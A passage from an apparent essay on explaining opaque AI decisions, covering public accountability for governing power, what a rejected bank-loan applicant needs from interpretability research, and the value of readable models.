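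Some of this information should be public. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. A private letter to each rejected applicant wouldn't meet that requirement, because nobody could see how the bank treats applicants in general. Machine-found proofs need much lighter rules. A journal could accept a checked proof as establishing a theorem and publish papers that explain it later.

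A scientist may want interpretability research to name every feature in a network, but the applicant would benefit more from methods that reliably predict what would change a decision, or that reveal when a strange-looking factor is a familiar one such as postcode. Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools for reading a model's activations are weak at such predictions. The applicant would also benefit from research on readable models. If one predicted defaults as well as the bank's network, the bank would lose its excuse even if nobody ever described the factor.
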